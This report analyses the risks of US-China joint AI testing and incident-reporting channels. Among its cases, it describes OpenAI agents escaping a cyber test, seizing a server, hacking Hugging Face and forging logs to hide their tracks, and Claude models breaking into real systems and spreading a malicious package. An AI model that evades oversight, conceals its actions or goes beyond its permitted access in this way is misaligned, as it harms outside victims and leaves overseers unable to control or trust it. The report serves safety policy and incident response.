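# Risks of joint international AI testing and crisis channels: leaked capabilities, false warnings and escalation

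## Joint AI tests and crisis channels: what they are and what exists in 2026

Joint AI testing means that two or more states, or their institutes, evaluate an AI system together or by a shared method. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network without human help. A crisis channel is a standing line for urgent messages between governments, with named people at each end. Washington and Moscow set up the best-known one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments have since built others for naval encounters and cyberattacks. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one for AI incidents. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models.

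Joint tests and crisis channels carry risks when the participants are rivals. Capability leakage happens when a rival gains useful knowledge, access or skill through cooperation meant for safety. Escalation can follow when a government receives a false or dishonest warning, or misreads a true one, and responds as if it were under attack. Securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat and so justifying secrecy and exceptional measures, may limit how much cooperation is possible.

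### Testing together

Suppose two governments want to know whether new AI models can find and exploit a flaw in the software that runs a water utility. They could find out in several ways, which differ greatly in how much each side sees.

The least demanding option is to exchange methods. Each side describes the tasks it would set the model, how it would score the attempts, and how much work it would put into elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that draw the best performance out of a model. Neither side shares a model or has to report a score.

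In parallel testing, each side runs the same tests in its own facilities, and the two then compare results. This means sharing the test tasks themselves, not just descriptions of them. The results can be hard to compare because a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which is how well the testers draw out its abilities. If the two teams test different models and get different scores, the gap may come from the models or from the testers' skill.

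The most extensive form of cooperation is joint testing of a single model, where the two teams may watch each other work. Their access can range from sending questions through an interface to holding the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Government AI safety and security institutes, which evaluate advanced systems, have run joint exercises among friendly countries since 2024, but neither the United States nor China has announced one with the other.

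Most proposals for the US and China start with modest steps. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends regular meetings between technical experts in the two governments, who would share information, plans and research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. The meetings would exclude any trading of concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models could come later, once the meetings have restored some trust, and any talks on export controls would run separately. In EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Brookings fellow Kyle Chan similarly suggests beginning with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hinder even those.

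### Hotlines, notification duties and contact points

Strictly, a hotline is a communication line that governments can use for any message but are not obliged to use, though people often apply the word to any crisis channel. A notification duty is a promise to tell another state about particular kinds of incidents, tests or actions that it might otherwise misread. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches. A contact point is a named office, usually with technical staff, that the other government knows how to reach.

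A working arrangement tends to need more than one of these. A duty to notify is of little use if nobody answers the call, and a well-staffed line can go unused throughout a crisis if no rule specifies when to use it. An AI incident is also much harder to define than a missile launch, so a notification duty for AI needs more drafting than the missile agreement did.

Logogram's newsletter post *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* sets out a design for a bilateral channel, on the grounds that the two countries lead in frontier AI and that a small number of parties is easier to coordinate. The channel would carry only technical information about incidents, and officials would keep it working through routine exchanges outside emergencies. Its use would be voluntary and would cover dangers the two countries share: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft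 by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Clearly hostile incidents that one state attributes to another would go through other channels.

That last rule sensibly keeps accusations off the line, but it is hard to apply in the first hours of an incident. A government that finds an AI agent inside its networks may not know whether the agent malfunctioned or was run by criminals or a rival's intelligence service. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche raises this concern in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The US and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

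Crisis channels also differ from back channels, the informal or secret routes that run outside normal diplomacy. The 2026 AI talks also used a back channel. The Reuters article *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described how Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. A go-between like Mundie can help get a crisis channel agreed, but he can't replace the duty officer who staffs it.

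### From Geneva to the September summit

The United States and China held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the technical ministries. Washington raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing objected to American export controls on AI chips. Both sides published friendly summaries, but they issued no joint statement, agreed on no project and set no date for another round. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

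After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the US and Chinese governments' dealings on AI were mostly about chip controls. They took up AI safety again when Trump visited China in May 2026. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but moments later said he wanted some. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models.

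By early September, according to Chen, American officials wanted the planned meeting to cover the monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks. They had suggested that AI laboratories in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent such attacks. They also wanted to discuss distillation, the training of one model on another model's output, which US officials accuse Chinese companies of using to copy American systems. The agenda therefore included a complaint about leaked capabilities before the two sides had shared anything. Chen described the meeting as the first official bilateral talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's second term began.

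A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under that trade mechanism, but the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials meeting in New York before the summit discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

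Diplomats and security officials ran the talks in 2024, but in 2026 the Treasury and China's trade negotiators ran them, alongside talks on tariffs and investment. The change may matter. The trade negotiators meet often and both leaders care about their talks, but a breakdown over tariffs could also disrupt the AI talks. This arrangement is also quite different from the standing group of technical specialists that Brookings had in mind.

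### The two September texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from September 23 to 25. The White House published its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of September 25, and China published its list of outcomes the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from the White House fact sheet and China's State Council side by side, which makes the differences easy to see.

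| | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
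| Channel | Bilateral, for "SI incidents" | Bilateral, for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The passages match so closely that the two teams probably agreed the wording in advance. The obvious difference is the name for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. If the new term is only another label for the same technology, as the White House appears to intend, the change would not affect the substance. But researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Unless "incident" is defined, an official who took the phrase in that sense could conclude that a failure of an ordinary commercial model did not count as one.

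The full Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight items. It also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the military work. Two channels are therefore in preparation, one for AI and one for military crises. The Chinese list does not specify which would carry a warning about, for example, a malfunctioning AI-controlled military drone.

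Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was quick to write that the US-China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### What the governments have not published

Each government has published only one sentence about the channel, and neither sentence sets a time limit for sending or answering a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what notifications each side would give the other. Almost two months later, on November 17, EconoTimes found that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable, or what either government should do after an alert.

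The available hints about what would trigger an alert do not quite agree. According to Stan, American officials went into the talks before the summit proposing to limit alerts to incidents grave enough to threaten national security. Bessent later spoke of either government quickly notifying the other of a serious incident involving its models, which sounds more like each side reporting on its own companies.

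Chen recounts that in July 2026 nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to try to hide their tracks. Whether the US would have to notify China of such an incident depends on the criteria used. Under Bessent's description it might well have to, since American models caused a serious incident. Under a national security test it might not, if officials saw the matter as one company's software damaging another company. The incident would probably count as a loss of control under Logogram's criteria. Neither government has said how it would treat such a case.

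So far, there is only a promise on paper of a line, possibly with a contact point at each end. There is no notification duty yet, because no public text specifies what either side must report.

### November, and the meeting planned for Miami

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The two sides would also discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. Exchanging methods is the most limited form of joint testing, and in the quoted remarks Bessent does not promise shared test tasks, common results or access to a model. According to EconoTimes,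 China's public summary listed neither the exchange of practices nor the discussion of human judgment, so both are best read as the American agenda.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement.

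In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. The United States thus pursued cooperation with China on incidents and competition over hardware within days of each other.

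It is unconfirmed whether the exchange planned for November took place. Neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor Bessent's remarks, as reported by Reuters, mention a session of the AI dialogue. This is weak evidence that the session was delayed, because officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange.

Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists the tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce as the issues left for that meeting, but nothing on AI.

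## What shared tests and warnings are meant to achieve

Before the September summit, Bessent described the proposed channel as a way of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, modest voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They have no enforcement or verification, and they would not slow AI development in either country or change which one is ahead.

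Any benefit must therefore come from information. A government that hears of a danger in time can defend itself, and it is less likely to treat an accident as an attack if it gets an explanation. Two governments that run the same test should reach similar beliefs about what a model can do, and by pooling incident reports they may notice patterns that neither would see alone. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of several outside organizations, and how news of those break-ins spread is a fair test of whether sharing information brings these benefits.

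### Time to defend

A warning is most useful to a victim that hasn't noticed the breach. On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government agency Services Australia twelve weeks later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach about two weeks after that. He said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The agent did open some non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*.

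The damage seems to have been small, but Services Australia could not check until September. With an earlier warning, it could have closed the hole and searched its other systems sooner. That search mattered because three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

A line between governments would not have fixed this by itself. Australia and the United States are close allies, and their officials can already phone each other. The delay arose before any official had something to pass on, and how much of it was avoidable depends on when OpenAI found the break-in. A duty officer in Washington can only warn Beijing about what American companies have reported. Delays can also follow the warning, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts to describe some in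 Canberra.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was harder to warn about. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13 while looking for the answers to a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious traffic inside OpenAI's research network on June 27. Responders found that agents were using a software-package server to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed cyber testing on July 7. The next day, agents got onto the internet through another flaw.

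OpenAI did not know in advance that Hugging Face would be the target, so it could not have sent a specific warning. A rule requiring companies to report any agent that seizes part of its test environment might have led to a general warning on July 5, but a foreign government probably could not have done much with it. A hospital in Chengdu, for example, could not work out what to patch from the news that a model had taken over a server at OpenAI. Details of the flaw in the server software were more useful, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, on July 6.

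### An accident that looks like an attack

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, shares Christopher LaRoche's worry that one government could mistake a technical failure in the other country for an attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao argues that when trust is low, a government may have little time or information to tell a failure from an attack before it retaliates. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security, also speaks of the two countries "sleepwalking" into a conflict.

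Hugging Face spent several days in the kind of uncertainty that Xiao describes. It detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on July 16. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but not which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It did not realize for another three days that its own agents were responsible. After a new alert on July 19, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored online. The two companies compared their findings on July 20 and found that some of the logins matched. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

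If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have asked Washington on July 17 whether the intruder was American, and Washington could have truthfully replied that it knew of no such operation. By July 20, that answer would have looked like a lie. Avoiding this would have taken more than a call between diplomats. The channel would have had to carry technical details, such as the stolen logins and the server name, to people who could check them against company records.

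Early explanations can also be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cyber tests. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation and Claude appeared to believe them. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now thought that Claude had been biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models had also been reckless. It was reasonable for Anthropic to publish quickly and correct itself later, but a rival government might see a changed story as proof of a cover-up. Anyone sending a first explanation through a crisis channel should therefore mark it as provisional.

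### Contact points and regular meetings

Xiao suggests that the relevant agencies start by designating AI emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. The subjects would include major safety incidents, unexpected behavior by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities.

The hard part is deciding who should answer. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialized safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI but governments have the authority to manage a national crisis. OpenAI had a similar gap internally. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July the significance of the agents' message board, which responders had already found. A ministry official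 reading a short summary from abroad would probably understand even less.

To help narrow the gap, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would form working groups under a coordinating body. The groups would set notification procedures, agree on definitions, exchange information routinely and review incidents together. Godek and Elmgren borrow the format from a US-China agreement on military encounters at sea, and argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

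*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the US nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, also calls for Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. Kelly had gone to Shanghai and Beijing in April with two researchers from other organizations to discuss loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. Their account of the trip, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), argues that staying away would not reduce the risk and would leave Americans absent while others built the frameworks. Kelly also presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of loss of control. If both governments watched for the same signs, even a short message would be easier to interpret. The trip is only modest evidence for regular contact, since the three describe friendly conversations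 but no misunderstanding that the conversations cleared up.

Xiao adds the political condition that governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. By early September, when Xiao wrote, Bessent had already floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

### The same picture of a danger

The main argument for joint testing is that it creates shared situational awareness, in which rivals have similar, accurate information about risks, capabilities and current incidents. Each government now learns about the other's models from its own tests, intelligence and what companies publish, and has reason to discount anything the other side announces.

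Xiao cites a case in which China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. US officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models at the time. Findings by one country's testers about the other's products are easy to dismiss as politics. If American and Chinese testers had agreed on a method in advance and both found the same flaw, they could move on to how to fix it.

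Shared tests and warnings can help even if the two sides do not reveal everything. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) sets a limited aim: each side should see enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about those fears, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), argues that the two sides do not need broad trust either. But Thorbecke notes that a social media account linked to CCTV, China's state broadcaster, has warned that Washington might use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology.

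A common test probably would not have prevented the July break-in, because testers already knew about the danger and the agents still got out. The UK AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved, were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. OpenAI (2026) cited that work when it disclosed the incident on July 21.

A common test could still have made the explanation easier to believe. If an American official says that a model escaped from a test and hacked a company on its own, a Chinese counterpart who has never seen a model do anything similar may take this for a cover story. A counterpart who had watched models attempt such attacks in a joint exercise would find it more plausible. This added credibility may be the most valuable thing shared tests could bring to a crisis channel. Both sides would only need to recognize this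 kind of failure, which they could do without inspecting each other's best models.

Government tests can also go wrong. On August 4, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cyber test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Rivals running a joint cyber test would need a way to warn each other about accidents in the test itself.

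### Patterns in pooled reports

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure is the strongest evidence for sharing incident reports. Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In one, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. Anthropic notified the three affected organizations on July 27. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30.

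That first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Other companies disclosed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

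Anthropic needed only a day to find incidents it had missed for months, because OpenAI's disclosure showed it what to look for. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. If companies had been sharing reports of such minor events, Anthropic might have checked its records almost two months sooner, and some victims would have learned of the incidents sooner.

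The number of reports can mislead, though. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. The later ones make a pattern more likely, but all four Claude incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had left the internet connected. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get out. A shared database that recorded only "model reached the internet" would not distinguish these causes, so reports need to include them. Every model in these cases was American, and the United States would gain most from pooling reports if Chinese laboratories also disclosed their incidents.

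### Could companies do this without governments?

There is a serious case that public reports could provide shared warnings. Hugging Face's public post led OpenAI to contact it, and the two companies worked out directly whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's public disclosure then led Anthropic to begin its own search. Public reports also reach every defender, including those in countries outside any US-China arrangement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's July statement that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

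Xiao writes that the OpenAI agent was "ultimately contained with assistance from" an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and presents this as a sign of the importance of international cooperation. Hugging Face describes a narrower role for the model. Commercial AI services had blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did this without any official channel to China, so the episode is better evidence for making capable models openly available than for a government channel.

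Companies don't always disclose incidents promptly, and they can't speak for governments. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A company may also know of a flaw that it cannot safely publish until others have patched it. Many victims, such as hospitals or power companies, have no working relationship with a foreign AI laboratory, and a government contact point could help find the right person when a company's messages go unanswered. Above all, OpenAI can tell Beijing that its agent malfunctioned, but it cannot vouch for what American intelligence agencies were doing. Only Washington can try to do that, though Beijing may not believe it.

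Judging by the 2026 record, public disclosure and direct contact between companies look like the better tools for spreading lessons and cleaning up after a break-in. The case for a government channel is stronger in the hours when one state suspects another of attacking it. None of these break-ins is known to have raised such a suspicion. When an American agent entered an Australian government portal, Albanese raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described it in a speech at the United Nations. He treated the breach as a company's failure, which is easier to do when the company comes from an allied country.

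## What a joint AI test can reveal to a rival

A Chinese official who has watched an American model attempt cyberattacks in a joint test may find it easier to believe that a later break-in was an accident. The official also learns more about American models and how Americans test them, though how much more depends on what the hosts choose to show.

Take again the two governments that want to know whether new models can exploit a flaw in a water utility's software. They need a model, questions to set it, elicitation, a grading method and a record of the results, plus people and computers to run the test. A visiting team could learn something from every one of these. Roughly:

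| Layer | What a rival could learn | Value to the rival | Can the host withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How it answers or, with the weights, everything it can do | Low for a public model, very high for secret weights | Yes, by allowing only queries or testing a public model |
| Questions | What the host fears, and tasks to train on | High for weapons and hacking, low for school mathematics | Partly, but the partner must then take the test's quality on trust |
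| Elicitation | How to get more out of many models | High and immediate | Yes, but the scores become hard to compare |
| Grading | What a correct answer contains | Depends on the subject | Partly |
| Results | A model's strengths and gaps, and sometimes a new discovery | Usually modest, occasionally enormous | Transcripts yes, scores no |
| Staff | Practical skill, and who has it | Moderate, growing with time | Hardly, once teams work side by side |
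| Computers | Hardware, security measures and software flaws | High for an intelligence service | Yes, if each side uses its own |

### Copying a model through its answers

A joint test doesn't require handing over the model's weights, because the host can keep the model on its own computers and let the partner send it questions through an interface. A rival that obtained the weights could run the model freely, remove its safeguards and train it further.

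A rival with query access can still distill a model without seeing its weights. The rival sends the model a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to respond in a similar way. If the answers show the model's reasoning, the new model can learn the steps as well as the conclusions. A test log consists of prompts and answers, so a partner who keeps the log has some training data.

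In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, with the aim of improving their own models.

A joint test would produce far fewer answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a cyber test with about 130,000 attempts, less than 1 percent of the number of exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. But some test answers are worth more than ordinary ones. Companies train their models to refuse many requests about weapons and hacking. Testers looking for the upper limit of a model's abilities may have to reword their prompts to reduce refusals, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the same network under its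 new name. The test log could then contain answers that ordinary customers can't easily get. The distillation risk is therefore greatest when the model is unreleased or the testers have got past its refusals.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoided part of this problem in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Both companies got an outside check on their products without giving a rival access to unreleased models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

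### Questions that double as a target

The questions in a weapons test show which steps experts consider difficult. A realistic test for the water utility needs a close copy of its control software, which would show a visiting team what the utility runs and where the hosts think it is weak.

A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that a quantitative test could provide "a guiding measure" for developers who want a model to have it. Developers rely heavily on trial and error, changing the training data or the method and then checking whether the change helped. With a good test, they can try many changes and keep the ones that raise the score. An automatic grader helps even more, because developers can use its output as the reward in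 reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

A rival already has public hacking tests to aim at. Cybench, which the institutes have used repeatedly, has 40 professional-level exercises in breaking into systems. A new cyber test would help a rival only if it were harder or more realistic than the public ones. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods, but to withhold cyber datasets, material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and techniques for getting past safeguards. That advice concerns publication in general, so the case for withholding such material from a rival is stronger.

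Secrecy also protects the test. NAAIMES points out that a model trained on a test's contents may score higher than it would on unfamiliar questions. A rival that had the questions could also train a model to fail them so that it looks harmless. The host would then need new questions to test the rival's models.

Grading rules need similar care. The answer key to a multiple-choice test on school mathematics reveals nothing sensitive, but the marking guide for an open question about weapons can be more dangerous than the question, because it lists what a correct answer must contain.

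### Why elicitation is the easiest thing to take home

A good way of prompting or equipping a model will often work on other models too, whereas a set of weights is a single model and a test question only measures what a model can do. A visiting team could try the method at home within days, without new chips. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which significantly improved performance on many tasks. Developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models.

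A pilot exercise that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran before its first meeting showed the size of the effect. British, Singaporean and American teams gave the same model the same reading-comprehension test, which includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The British team used basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and it scored 82.7.

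Elicitation doesn't always make such a difference. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later exercise on hacking ability, found no significant effect from changing the agents' prompts. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in one attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), brought almost no extra successes. UK AISI's summary of the same work, *International joint testing exercise*, cautions that this may not hold for more capable models.

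General advice on elicitation is already public, in the NAAIMES guide among other places, and rivals could discuss it without revealing much. The sensitive part is what a laboratory has learned from long work with its best model on dangerous tasks. The host has the most reason to hide this knowledge, but the partner needs it to tell whether a model is harmless or the test was half-hearted.

### Working side by side

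Teams pass on skills even when they don't exchange documents. During the 2024 pilot, experts from the three institutes met every week. Their scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, so they shared code and reviewed the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent.

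Nothing in that exercise was sensitive. In a cyber test, though, a similar session would show a visiting team how experienced testers work out why an agent is failing, which is hard to learn from a written report.

Bucknall and colleagues note that joint exercises can require privileged access to testing systems and models, which a partner could compromise. A foreign team with such access to OpenAI's research network in early July 2026 might have found the previously unknown software flaws that the agents exploited. Secure testing methods can reduce this danger, and running the test in separate facilities avoids most of it.

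### When the result is the secret

A host can usually share a score without the transcript behind it. The results that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed on December 5, 2026, show why the distinction matters. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They urged everyone to move to those standards faster.

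The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

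If Chinese testers had been taking part, the two governments could not have decided afterwards who should know. Cybench's tasks have known solutions, so solving them reveals only the model's ability. But a model working on an open problem can produce new knowledge, which it shares with everyone who reads the transcript. Rivals would need to leave such problems out of a joint test, or agree beforehand that the host reads the transcripts first.

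From the announcement alone, foreign cryptographers now know that some algorithms in current use have mathematical weaknesses, that AI models can help find them, and that the US post-quantum standards are not the place to look. But silence would have given network operators less reason to hurry. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, US agencies had said only that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which mixed messages confused even cybersecurity experts and cryptocurrencies plunged. A warning without details protects the method but leaves people to guess how serious the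 danger is, and a rival government would have to guess too.

Anthropic publishes some of its cryptographic results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30, Anthropic published new methods for attacking the post-quantum standards with a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Anthropic seems to publish attacks that are impractical or whose targets are not in use, and to withhold those that affect systems people rely on. Testers can apply this sensible rule only once they know what the model has found.

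### Which safety work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety research rivals can share, and point out that rivals sometimes have good reason to share it. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from a lower chance of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

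The researchers identify four risks:

- Joint work could advance the most capable AI systems in general, because some safety techniques also improve performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is their example.
- It could help a rival catch up with the country in the lead.
- It could expose secrets outside AI, such as details of the digital infrastructure that a cyber test is meant to protect.
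- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software.

They then apply these risks to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation.

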